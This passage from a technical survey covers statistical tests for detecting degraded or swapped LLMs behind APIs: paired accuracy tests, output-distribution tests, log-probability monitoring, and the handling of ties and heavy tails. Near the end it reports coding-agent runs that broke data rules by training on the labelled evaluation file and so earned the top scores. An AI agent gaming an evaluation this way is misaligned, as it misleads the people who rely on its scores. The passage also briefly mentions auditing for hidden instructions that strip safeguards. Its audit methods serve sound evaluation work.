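With several benchmarks, the null hypothesis is that accuracy is unchanged on all of them. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test to the totals.
- The largest-drop test computes (*L* − *G*)/√(*L* + *G*) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. It compares this with simulated data in which every flip is a coin toss.
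- Fisher's method calculates a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If the benchmarks are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

Their simulations cover up to 20 benchmarks, with flips on 10% of items. The pooled test detected the shift most often when accuracy fell by 0.4 points on every benchmark, while the largest-drop test did best when accuracy fell by 1.6 points on a single benchmark. Fisher's method came between the other two in both cases. The pooled test also has the advantage of not depending on how the evaluator divides the items into benchmarks.

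Because nobody knows beforehand how a degradation will be spread, Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests is significant. With a 5% threshold for each test, the combined rule can have a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. The actual rate is lower because the three tests use the same flips, but an evaluator who needs a guaranteed 5% has to lower the threshold for each test to 1.67%.

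### Results on 25,000 items

Kübler and colleagues applied the tests to a suite of six benchmarks with 25,282 items. They first made four changes to the 8B model's setup that should not affect its quality: repeating the run, changing the serving software, using one graphics processor instead of eight, and using an older type. Rounding errors can change an answer, so between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped even with random sampling turned off. Losses and gains nearly balanced, and no p-value was below 0.56.

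They then tested models that store some of their numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. The table shows one of the reruns and four of these models. The 70B model has 20,282 items because its baseline failed on the mathematics benchmark for technical reasons.

| Model | Losses | Gains | Drop (points) | Flips | Pooled p | Largest-drop p | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain rerun | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
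| 8B, FP8 (8-bit weights and activations) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, w8a16 (8-bit weights only) | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, KV-FP8 (8-bit attention) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.000017 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 70B, KV-FP8 (8-bit attention) | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

The 0.79-point drop is the best evidence for pairing. All three tests detect it easily, whereas treating the two overall scores as independent would give a p-value of about 0.04.

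The 0.29-point drop is less certain. Kübler and colleagues present it as a sign of how sensitive their approach is. Two of its p-values are below 5%, but none is below 1.67%, so the drop is not significant after correcting for three tests. It would be significant if the evaluator had chosen the pooled test in advance.

For the w8a16 model, losses outnumber gains most clearly on two small benchmarks, GPQA (17 losses, 4 gains) and MuSR (10 losses, 3 gains). These account for only 27 of its 577 losses, so they have little effect on the pooled test. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, 163 gains and 138 losses are enough to offset them. Fisher's method detects the change even at the stricter threshold. But w8a16 is one of six compressed versions of the model in the experiment, so a single p-value of 0.013 could be due to chance.

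Items on which both versions always agree cost money to run but add nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and removed the items whose score never changed, more than 40% of the total. The remaining items accounted for 86% of the flips for the 4-bit model and 89% for KV-FP8. The trimmed set is suitable for detecting degradation, but its scores cannot be compared with published ones.

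A high flip rate alone does not show that a model is worse. The FP8 and KV-FP8 versions of the 8B model have almost the same flip rate, but only KV-FP8 lost accuracy. The FP8 version's 8.7% flip rate is still evidence that the model changed, since the harmless changes never flipped more than 2.8% of items. McNemar's test does not use this evidence because its result depends only on the balance of losses and gains.

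### Gains and losses that cancel

Commercial updates can change the success rates of many items, raising some and lowering others. Xu and Wu also tested GPT-5.5, which came between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each item, they compared 50 answers from one version with 50 from the other. They counted a change as reliable if the item's success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The results for the step from GPT-5.5 to Sol are as follows.

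| Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Omni-MATH (hard) | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Reliable gains and losses also occurred together on every benchmark in the other two comparisons, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to Sol. Chance does not explain them, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels within each item, at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles produced no reliable change. The percentages are probably higher than on a typical suite, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which these models succeed only some of the time. They also queried the models one after another over two weeks, so server changes may have contributed to the gains and losses.

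A one-sided pooled test can miss losses like these. Xu and Wu drew one answer per item at random from each version, as an ordinary benchmark run would produce. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, there were 76 losses and 59 gains, for a pooled p-value of about 0.08. IFBench alone had 47 losses and 25 gains, and the largest-drop test gives a p-value of about 0.013. The gains on SuperGPQA partly hide the decline in instruction following. If the suite had about 1,450 SuperGPQA items instead of 500, with gains at the same rate, the pooled test would show no net loss.

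The largest-drop test does not help when gains and losses cancel within a benchmark. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the IFBench score fell by only 2.0 points, but 13.3% of the prompts became reliably worse and 10.7% reliably better. The single draw gave 31 losses and 32 gains, with a p-value of 0.6 on McNemar's test. Like every other test of average scores, Hotelling's T-squared on the benchmark scores has the same limitation. With enough runs it would detect the 2.0-point drop, but it would not show that about a quarter of the prompts had changed.

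Changes that cancel also make it harder to detect a net loss. As before, let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the probabilities that the old and new versions answer item *i* correctly. If each version answers once, independently, the probability of a flip on item *i* is

*a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) + (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)².

The last term is real change and the rest is randomness in the answers. McNemar's test divides by the total number of flips, so real changes in both directions count as noise. T-squared on item differences also counts them as noise.

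An evaluator can avoid cancellation by keeping the items separate and testing the sum of (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)² over all items, because gains and losses both increase this sum. The statistic that Chen and Qin proposed for profiles with more benchmarks than runs estimates this sum if each item is treated as a benchmark. As with T-squared, a permutation test can supply the p-value. The test still compares mean vectors, but they have 900 components instead of three.

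The drawback is that models must answer each question repeatedly. Across all nine combinations of upgrade and benchmark, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes. Their single draw showed no flip in 232 of these and a flip in the wrong direction in 18.

### Comparing the text of the answers

Marking an answer right or wrong reduces a text to one bit. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the texts themselves. Its null hypothesis is that, for every prompt in the test, both versions produce each possible answer with the same probability. It compares answers to the same prompt using the kernel statistic from the discussion of multivariate ranks. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same character or token (a word or part of a word). If similarity depended only on correctness, the statistic would compare the versions' accuracy on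 each prompt, so testing scored items is a special case of this method.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of open models. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

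*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks instead. The test requires a trusted local copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights. It has four steps.

1. The auditor gets one answer from the API and *m* = 100 answers from the local copy for each of *n* prompts.
2. The auditor gives each answer a score that measures how unusual it is for the local copy. At every position in the answer, the local copy orders all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the actual tokens' places in that order.
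3. The auditor computes the API answer's rank among the local answers, *r* = (number of lower scores + *U* × number of equal scores)/*m*, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the API answer scores higher than 70 local answers and ties with 10, its rank falls at random between 0.70 and 0.80.
4. If the API serves the same model, the ranks are close to uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them and measures the departure from uniformity with the Cramér-von Mises statistic, 1/(12*n*) + Σ[(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]².

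The random number *U* matters because texts are discrete and scores can tie. Without it, the ranks would pile up at certain values even if nothing had changed.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the kernel test, giving each test 100 API answers. They replaced a growing share of the answers with answers from a compressed model and averaged each test's power over all shares from 0 to 100%.

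| Compressed model | Rank test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

The rank test is clearly better than the kernel test on two of the 4-bit models. Neither test reliably detects the 8-bit models, and for Gemma and Mistral the rank test's power is no higher than its nominal 5% size. Both tests are much better at detecting hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the kernel test.

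Strict equality of outputs is a demanding null hypothesis. When Zhu and colleagues compared a model with itself running on a different type of graphics processor, the rank test rejected equality in 6% to 9% of trials and the kernel test in 8% to 14%, instead of the expected 5%. Honest providers also choose different sampling settings and default instructions, which change the text but not the model.

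*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore calibrates its tests on a range of legitimate settings. With thresholds high enough for that range, adapted versions of the rank and kernel tests had no power against an API that used another model for 10% of 200 requests. The company's own test first adjusts for an overall change in how predictable the answers are, then counts the answers that still look unusual. Its power in the four main comparisons ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints.

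### Monitoring with a single token

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses these to monitor models at very low cost. The monitor repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and averages each candidate's log probability. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods, and shuffling the responses between the periods gives a p-value.

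In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Detection accuracy, measured as the probability that the statistic is higher for a modified model than for an unmodified one, was 0.915 for log probabilities and 0.670 for the kernel test. A test based on the change in accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities, $146 with the kernel test and $332 with the algebra questions. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

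Running the permutation test at the 5% level every hour would have produced about 19,000 false alarms over the 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring on 189 commercial endpoints. The researchers instead reported a change when the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which gave 37 suspected changes. This rule is strict, but it has no stated false-alarm rate, and no provider confirmed a change. Of the four companies contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

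*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the output token. The test relies on finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. With random sampling turned off, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, but even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie. In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if a token appears in only one of the two periods.

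Their error bounds show that this form needs more data than they collected each day. If two tokens are equally likely, three new replies are all the same a quarter of the time, so one prompt would give a false alarm on about one day in four. For 53 commercial endpoints, they therefore used up to five prompts and reported only differences that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirms one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a larger, newer one.

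This is also a threshold rule without a calibrated false-alarm rate. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates e-values, a form of evidence that a monitor can check at any time while keeping the false-alarm rate below a stated bound.

### Changed answers and lost quality

Those who prefer scores reply that outputs can change without a change in quality. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the kernel test rejected one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports a change that was probably just as superficial, since the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

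More generally, the distance between two sets of outputs is a poor predictor of the difference in their quality. Gao and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.39). Some of the largest distances were between models that both failed nearly every task but in different ways.

Tests on outputs also do not show whether a change was for better or worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and recommends following an alarm with a more thorough investigation. This suits a customer who mainly wants to know whether a provider has altered a model, because the customer needs to run the expensive benchmarks only after an alarm.

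Customers can identify what they have lost only by scoring individual answers, and sometimes they need more than one scoring rule. Xu and Wu found that the strict IFBench score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the loose score, which allows small differences in format, fell by only 0.04. Nearly all of the loss was therefore in exact formatting, and a company whose staff read the replies would hardly notice it.

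## Discrete scores: ties, unchanged answers and benchmarks at their ceiling

The efficiency results for rank tests assume continuous scores, which never tie. Most benchmarks score each answer 0 or 1, so about half or more of all pairs of answers tie. On such data, rank tests and tests of means are almost the same. The choice between them matters for graded answers and for averages, but then the size and power of a rank test also depend on how the evaluator handles ties.

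### Ranks and means agree on binary scores

Suppose the two versions answer separate sets of items, with *n*₁ answers from the old version and *n*₂ from the new one. Of these *N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ answers, *M* are correct. The wrong answers tie for the lowest ranks, and each gets the average of the ranks they occupy, (*N* − *M* + 1)/2. Each correct answer gets a rank that is *N*/2 higher. If *k* of the new version's answers are correct, its rank sum is

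*W* = *n*₂(*N* − *M* + 1)/2 + *kN*/2.

The difference in accuracy is *k*/*n*₂ − (*M* − *k*)/*n*₁. Shuffling the version labels does not change *M*, so this difference and the rank sum are both linear functions of *k*, and their permutation tests give the same p-value. Both tests are forms of Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table. Xu and Wu were therefore in effect using a rank-sum test when they applied Fisher's test to 50 answers from each model on every item.

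The large-sample versions also agree. If the old version gets 620 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 590 of another 1,000, the rank-sum *z* and the two-sample *t* are both 1.372. The rank-sum test concerns P(*X* < *Y*) + ½P(*X* = *Y*), the chance that a new score is higher than an old one, with ties counting half. If the old accuracy is *a* and the new accuracy is *b*, this equals ½ + (*b* − *a*)/2, so it depends only on the difference in accuracy, which is what the *t*-test estimates.

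When both versions answer the same items, each difference is −1, 0 or +1. Wilcoxon's signed-rank test drops the zeros, which leaves *L* losses and *G* gains. These *m* = *L* + *G* nonzero differences, or flips, all have an absolute value of 1, so each gets the average rank (*m* + 1)/2. The rank sum of the gains is *G*(*m* + 1)/2, which depends only on *G* for a given *m*, so the signed-rank test reduces to the sign test on flips, also known as McNemar's test.

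For example, suppose a new version has 120 losses and 90 gains on 1,000 items. The sign test gives *z* = 30/√210 = 2.070. The paired *t* follows from the same number:

*t*² = (*N* − 1)*z*² / (*N* − *z*²),

where *N* is now the number of items. This gives *t* = 2.074, and both p-values are 0.038. An exact sign test gives 0.045. Randomly flipping the signs of the differences does not change *m* either, which explains why Kübler and colleagues found almost identical p-values when they applied their permutation test to binary scores.

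The equivalence also holds for profiles of binary measures, such as strict and loose compliance with an instruction. Ranking each measure separately only changes its scale and origin, which does not affect T². Shuffling the labels therefore gives the same p-value for T² and the corresponding rank statistic.

On single answers, rank tests have an efficiency of 1 relative to tests on means. They neither lose the 5% efficiency they lose on normal data nor gain the advantage they have on heavy-tailed data.

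### Average ranks and small samples

Graded answers and run totals take more than two values, so rank tests and tests of means can give different results. The usual treatment again gives tied scores the average of the ranks they occupy. This reduces the variance of the rank sum. According to *On Steel's Test with Ties* (2023), the variance is

*n*₁*n*₂(*N* + 1)/12 − *n*₁*n*₂ Σ(*d*³ − *d*) / [12*N*(*N* − 1)],

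where *d* is the number of observations in each tied group. Leaving out the second term makes the test conservative, meaning that its size is below the stated level. The signed-rank test needs a similar correction. Without it, *z* in the flip example drops from 2.07 to 1.79 and the p-value rises from 0.038 to 0.073.

In small samples, the normal approximation can be wrong in the other direction. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks. In four runs, the old version solves 12, 13, 13 and 14 of them, and the new version solves 14, 15, 15 and 16. The new version's rank sum is 25.5, the highest possible. Because one run of each version scored 14, two of the 70 ways to assign the version labels to the runs give this rank sum, and two more give the lowest possible. The exact p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. The normal approximation, with the corrected variance and the usual continuity correction, gives 0.040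 and would raise an alarm.

Many evaluators would see only the second number. Sills (2024) reports in *On Integer partitions and the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic* that the statistics programs R and JMP switch to the normal approximation whenever there are ties, even in small samples, although R prints a warning. Sills also gives a simple way to get the exact distribution, which is to multiply together one factor (1 + *zq*ʳ) for each observation, where *r* is the observation's rank. In the product, the coefficient of *z*ⁿ*q*ʷ is the number of ways to choose *n* observations with a rank sum of *w*.

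This distribution depends on which observations tie. Five observations have 16 possible patterns of ties, and the probability of each pattern depends on the distribution of the scores, so no single table of critical values can cover them all. With ties, the rank-sum test is therefore distribution-free only conditionally on the observed pattern, and it loses its main theoretical advantage over a permuted T².

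Ties also make it harder to estimate standard errors for P(*X* < *Y*) + ½P(*X* = *Y*). Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, note that some existing estimators are valid only without ties and that others are biased in small samples. When a test uses a biased estimator, its simulated size reflects both this bias and the error of the normal approximation. The paper derives an unbiased estimator that is valid with ties.

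### Answers that did not change

In paired data, the most common tie is a difference of zero, meaning an item's score did not change. Zeros have little effect on the significance of a change in accuracy. With 120 losses and 90 gains, *z* is 2.070 whether the benchmark has 1,000 items or 100,000, and *t* falls only from 2.074 to 2.070. But the drop in accuracy shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.03, so an evaluator should report the size of the change along with the p-value.

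For graded scores, there are two common ways to handle zero differences. Wilcoxon dropped them before ranking, and most software still does so by default. In 1959 John Pratt proposed ranking all the differences first and dropping the zeros afterwards. The two methods agree on binary data, because all flips still share one rank.

On other data, Pratt's method gives less weight to the size of a change. If 900 of 1,000 graded answers are unchanged and the other differences don't tie, Wilcoxon's method gives the changed answers ranks from 1 to 100, while Pratt's gives them ranks from 901 to 1,000. Under Pratt's method, the largest change counts only 11% more than the smallest, so the test is close to a sign test. Which method has more power depends on the effect, and *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) describes the difference as slight.

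Either method keeps its false positive rate at or below the stated level if the differences are symmetric around zero and the evaluator gets the null distribution by flipping the signs of the nonzero differences. The same paper, which designs tests for confidential data, compares Pratt's statistic with a normal distribution that depends only on the total number of pairs. This shortcut can be very conservative. In the flip example, it would lower *z* from 2.07 to 1.47.

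### Breaking ties at random

An evaluator can also break ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, every ordering is then equally likely, so the standard tables apply and the test is distribution-free again.

Breaking ties at random reduces power because the random order adds noise. For two separate samples of binary answers with an overall accuracy of *p*, the efficiency relative to average ranks is about 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.27 at 90% and 0.03 at 99%. For paired answers, ordering the flips at random has an efficiency of about 0.75. Giving random signs to unchanged answers in a sign test lowers the efficiency further, to the flip rate, which is 0.21 in the example.

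The result also becomes hard to reproduce. With 120 losses and 90 gains, about 37% of the random orderings of the flips make the signed-rank test significant at the 5% level, so two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite conclusions. Fixing the random seed in advance makes the calculation repeatable, but the conclusion still depends on the seed.

*The uniform general signed rank test and its design sensitivity* (2019) addresses the same problem in a test that examines the largest differences first. The test is valid for any order of tied pairs that doesn't depend on the signs, but the order can change the result. The paper solves this with a statistic that takes one value for each tied group, whatever the order within it. Random tie-breaking is more useful when a method requires a continuous distribution, as Zhu and colleagues' test of whether ranks are uniform does.

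| Treatment | Size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average ranks, with shuffled labels or flipped signs | At most the stated level | Few possible p-values in small samples |
| Average ranks, normal approximation with corrected variance | Close to the stated level in large samples | Can be too high in small samples |
| Average ranks, uncorrected variance | Below the stated level in large samples | Loses power |
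| Random tie-breaking | Same as without ties | Loses power, and results vary between repetitions |

### Tied profiles and optimal transport

If two profiles are identical, swapping their grid points does not change the total squared distance, so the assignment that defines optimal transport ranks is not unique. Two binary measures per answer give only four possible profiles, and hundreds of answers may share each one.

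A program that breaks ties by their order in the data can cause false alarms. Suppose four runs of each version all score 100% on one benchmark, and the data file lists the old version first. The program could then give the old version ranks 1 to 4 and the new one ranks 5 to 8, which yields a p-value of 0.029 even though the scores are identical.

*Multivariate Rank-based Distribution-free Nonparametric Testing using Measure Transportation* (Deb and Sen, 2019) avoids this problem by requiring the profiles to have a probability density, but benchmark scores that count correct answers never have one.

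To restore exactness, the choice among the best assignments must not depend on the version labels. *Multivariate Symmetry* chooses uniformly at random among the best solutions when the signs are not unique, and proves that the test keeps its exact null distribution. The same approach works for tied profiles in a two-sample test, because random choice makes every matching of profiles to grid points equally likely when nothing has changed. In *Multivariate Ranks and Quantiles using Optimal Transport* (2019), each observation corresponds to a region of the reference distribution, and its rank is a random point in that region.

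Assigning identical profiles to their grid points at random has the same drawbacks as breaking ties at random in one dimension. The alternative is to give identical profiles the average of their grid points and then shuffle the labels. The test's size is still at most the stated level, but its null distribution again depends on the ties.

A continuous measure can break the ties. If each reply's profile contains its exact response time as well as its correctness, no two profiles are identical. The best assignment is then unique with probability 1, provided that no two grid points have the same response-time coordinate. A two-sample test therefore keeps its exact size under exchangeability, but the efficiency theorems still do not apply.

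### Simulated size with discrete scores

In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) measured how discreteness affects paired tests. The simulations imitate search engine scores, such as the share of relevant documents among the top *k* results, with *k* between 5 and 1,000. When *k* is 10, the difference between two systems can take only 21 values. For each setting, Urbano drew 100,000 samples with no true difference in the mean and applied both tests at the 5% level.

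| Pairs | Size of the t-test | Size of the signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7–4.4% | 0–0.2% |
| 50 | 4.9–5.0% | 4.7–4.9% |
| 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 5.0–5.1% |

Discreteness alone is therefore harmless in samples of 50 or more, at least for scores like these. With five pairs, an exact signed-rank test can never reject at the 5% level, so the few rejections in the table probably come from the normal approximation that software uses when there are ties. All the simulated differences are symmetric around zero, so the table does not cover skewed data.

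*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (Grendár, 2025) reports simulations of two separate samples with 15 observations each and between 10% and 99.8% ties. A version of the rank-sum test with a bias-corrected variance always had a false-positive rate below the stated level, but its power fell to zero in some small-sample settings where a second version, based on an unbiased variance estimate, could still detect differences. Grendár recommends the second version, which uses a permutation test when there are fewer than 20 observations in total.

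### When averages are continuous enough

How often runs tie depends on how widely their scores vary, not just on the *N* + 1 values that a score on *N* items can take. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the number of correct answers across runs of the same version. If the scores are roughly normal, two runs tie with a probability of about 0.28/*s*, and the tie correction lowers the variance of the rank sum by a fraction of about 0.09/*s*². For *s* = 5, about 6% of pairs tie and the correction is about 0.4%. For *s* = 1, the figures are about 28% and 9%.

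The theorems for continuous scores are thus a good guide once runs typically differ by several items, but runs may differ by less than that even on a large benchmark. If *a*ᵢ is the probability of a correct answer to item *i*, and the answers are independent, then *s*² is the sum of *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) over all items. If a model always gives the same result on 980 of 1,000 items and answers each of the other 20 correctly with probability 1/2, *s* is only 2.2 items.

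The theorems are less informative about averages for single items. Fifty answers per item allow 51 scores, but many items score 0 or 50 with both versions. In Xu and Wu's data, 1,868 of the 2,700 item-level comparisons between two versions were "practically equivalent", meaning that the confidence interval for the change in success rate was within 20 percentage points of zero. An item that the old version always solves cannot improve, so the assumption of an equal shift in every score fails however many times the evaluator repeats the question.

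Detecting a change on a particular item still requires repeated answers from each version. With one answer from each, Fisher's test always gives a p-value of 1. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four answers from each version, and more if the evaluator corrects for testing many items.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that little room for improvement remains. Xu and Wu's preliminary screening suggests that several popular benchmarks now contain few items that can reveal a change. They asked three GPT models 30 randomly chosen items from each candidate benchmark, ten times per item. An item counted as informative if at least one model answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Items that all three models always missed therefore counted as uninformative, just like items they always answered correctly. Only 2 items from MMLU-Pro, 8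 from GPQA Diamond and 8 from IFEval were informative, compared with 21 from the hard part of Omni-MATH. The samples are small, so the true share for MMLU-Pro could be from about 1% to 22%.

T² cannot include a benchmark on which every run of both versions scores 100%. A rank test can include it, but all the runs tie, so the p-value is 1. The evaluator can drop such a benchmark without affecting the size of a permutation test, because the decision to drop it does not depend on the version labels.

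T² can also fail when the evidence for a shift is overwhelming. Suppose the old version scores 100% in each of 20 runs and the new version scores 98% in each of 20 runs. The variance within each version is zero, so T² is undefined. A rank-sum test with shuffled labels gives a p-value of about 1 in 70 billion. A permutation test on the difference in means gives the same p-value, so the advantage comes from permutation, not ranks. T² can also be computed here if the within-version covariance matrix is replaced with the covariance matrix of all the pooled runs. Whenever both forms of T² are defined, they have the same permutation p-value.

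Near the ceiling, the variance may depend on a single run. If 19 of 20 paired differences are zero, the *t*-statistic is exactly 1 or −1, however large the remaining difference is, so a 40-point drop in one run gives the same p-value, 0.33, as the loss of one item. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases. An evaluator who worries about rare, large drops should look at the worst runs directly.

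When the observations are items, saturation leaves few flips, and the *t*-test becomes unreliable. With four losses and no gains on 1,000 items, the paired *t* is 2.00 and its p-value is 0.045, while the exact sign test gives 0.125. Among comparisons with exactly four flips, the *t*-test has a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 4.6% if five flips are expected, because it rarely rejects at other flip counts. The exact test's false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% at any flip count, but the test cannot detect a change with five flips or fewer.

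Evaluators can also create a ceiling by accident. Suppose both versions solve each of 1,000 items with probability 0.99, and the evaluator keeps only the items that the old version solved in its latest run, then uses that same run as the baseline. Any item whose result changes must then be a loss. The new version will miss about ten of the remaining items by chance, and a sign test with ten losses and no gains gives a p-value of 0.002, although the probability of solving each item has not changed. Selecting the items from separate runs, as Kübler and colleagues did when they shortened MMLU-Pro, avoids this false alarm.

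## Heavy tails, skewness and unequal spread

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, so no single score can be very extreme, but token counts, cost, response time and some reward scores have no natural upper limit. Heavy tails usually reduce the power of Hotelling's T-squared more than that of rank and sign tests. But rank tests also have problems when scores are skewed, when one version's scores vary more than the other's, or when failures are rare and very large.

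### Which measures have heavy tails

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) analyses 100 replies to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. On average, the 99th percentile of a prompt's reply lengths was 10.8 times the median, and the longest tenth of the replies contained 36% of the tokens. The average skewness was 3.1, compared with 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

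The paper also explains the long replies. A model stops when it samples an end marker, and in some replies the chance of stopping stays very low, for example inside an unfinished data structure. If this chance varies between replies and can come arbitrarily close to zero, the probability of a reply longer than *n* tokens falls only as a power of *n*. In practice, the provider's limit on reply length cuts off the tail.

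Other data show a milder pattern. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, give six example prompts for which the longest reply was two to four times the median length. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. The run that used the most tokens on a task typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Token use also varied most between runs on the tasks that used the most tokens.

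Averaging over many items makes the tails much lighter. If single replies have a skewness of 3.1, the average of 300 independent replies from the same distribution has a skewness of 3.1/√300, or 0.18, which is close to the normal distribution's 0. Heavy tails therefore matter most when each item is an observation, when a few tasks with very large values dominate the total, or when a run consists of one long task.

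In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Keeping these ten runs in the analysis raises the median standard deviation within a pairing from 0.0107 to 0.0133 and moves one pairing from fifth place to third by average score.

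### What one extreme run does to T-squared

An extreme value increases both the mean difference and its estimated standard error. Suppose that in 19 pairs of runs the new version costs $1 more on average, with a standard deviation of $1, and that it costs more in 16 of them. The paired *t* is 4.36 (p = 0.0004). In a twentieth pair, the new version gets stuck in a loop and costs $50 more. Adding this pair lowers *t* to 1.40 and raises the p-value to 0.18, even though it looks like further evidence of a cost increase. A sign test on all 20 pairs gives a p-value of 0.003.

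With several measures, the damage can be limited to one direction. If the extreme value affects only cost and grows without limit, T² approaches

1 + [*n*/(*n* − 2)] × (T² of the other measures in the other *n* − 1 pairs).

The test can then no longer detect a change in cost, but it can still detect a change in accuracy. When all the measures have heavy tails, it loses power in every direction.

A permutation test restores the exact size under exchangeability, but its power depends on the sign of the extreme value. In the cost example, randomly flipping the signs of the differences gives a p-value below 0.01. If the looping run had belonged to the old version, making the difference −$50, the p-value would be above 0.99, although the other 19 pairs are the same. The sign test would still give a p-value of 0.012.

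### When the usual thresholds fail

For symmetric data, heavy tails often leave the size of T² near or below its nominal level. In simulations by Hallin and Paindaveine, a nominal 5% test had a size of 4.6% for data from a Student *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Huang and Sen used 1 degree of freedom, for which the variance is infinite, and found a size of 3%.

Skewed data are a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the chi-squared approximation. If the observations have a finite moment of order *q*, with *q* between 2 and 3, the error shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power −(*q* − 2)/2. Halving the bound takes four times as many runs when *q* = 3 and 16 times as many when *q* = 2.5.

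These bounds limit the absolute error in a probability. An evaluator who divides a 5% false-alarm rate among many tests uses thresholds far out in the tail, where the relative error matters more. Liu and colleagues bound the relative error at a threshold of *x*² by a constant times

(1 + *x*)^*q* × *n*^(−(*q* − 2)/2),

provided that this quantity is small enough. With two benchmarks, *x* is 2.45 for a single 5% test and 3.90 when 100 tests share the 5%. For *q* = 2.5, the bound is then 2.4 times as large. Liu and colleagues also construct examples in which the error really is of this order, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

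Heavy tails can make a Hotelling-type test raise too many false alarms. One simulation tested 100 disease counts for association with two genetic markers in 1,000 simulated people, with a nominal 5% chance of any false alarm. When the counts had heavy upper tails and infinite third moments, a Hotelling-type test on the full sample had a false-alarm rate of 10% to 14%, compared with 4.2% when the counts had light tails.

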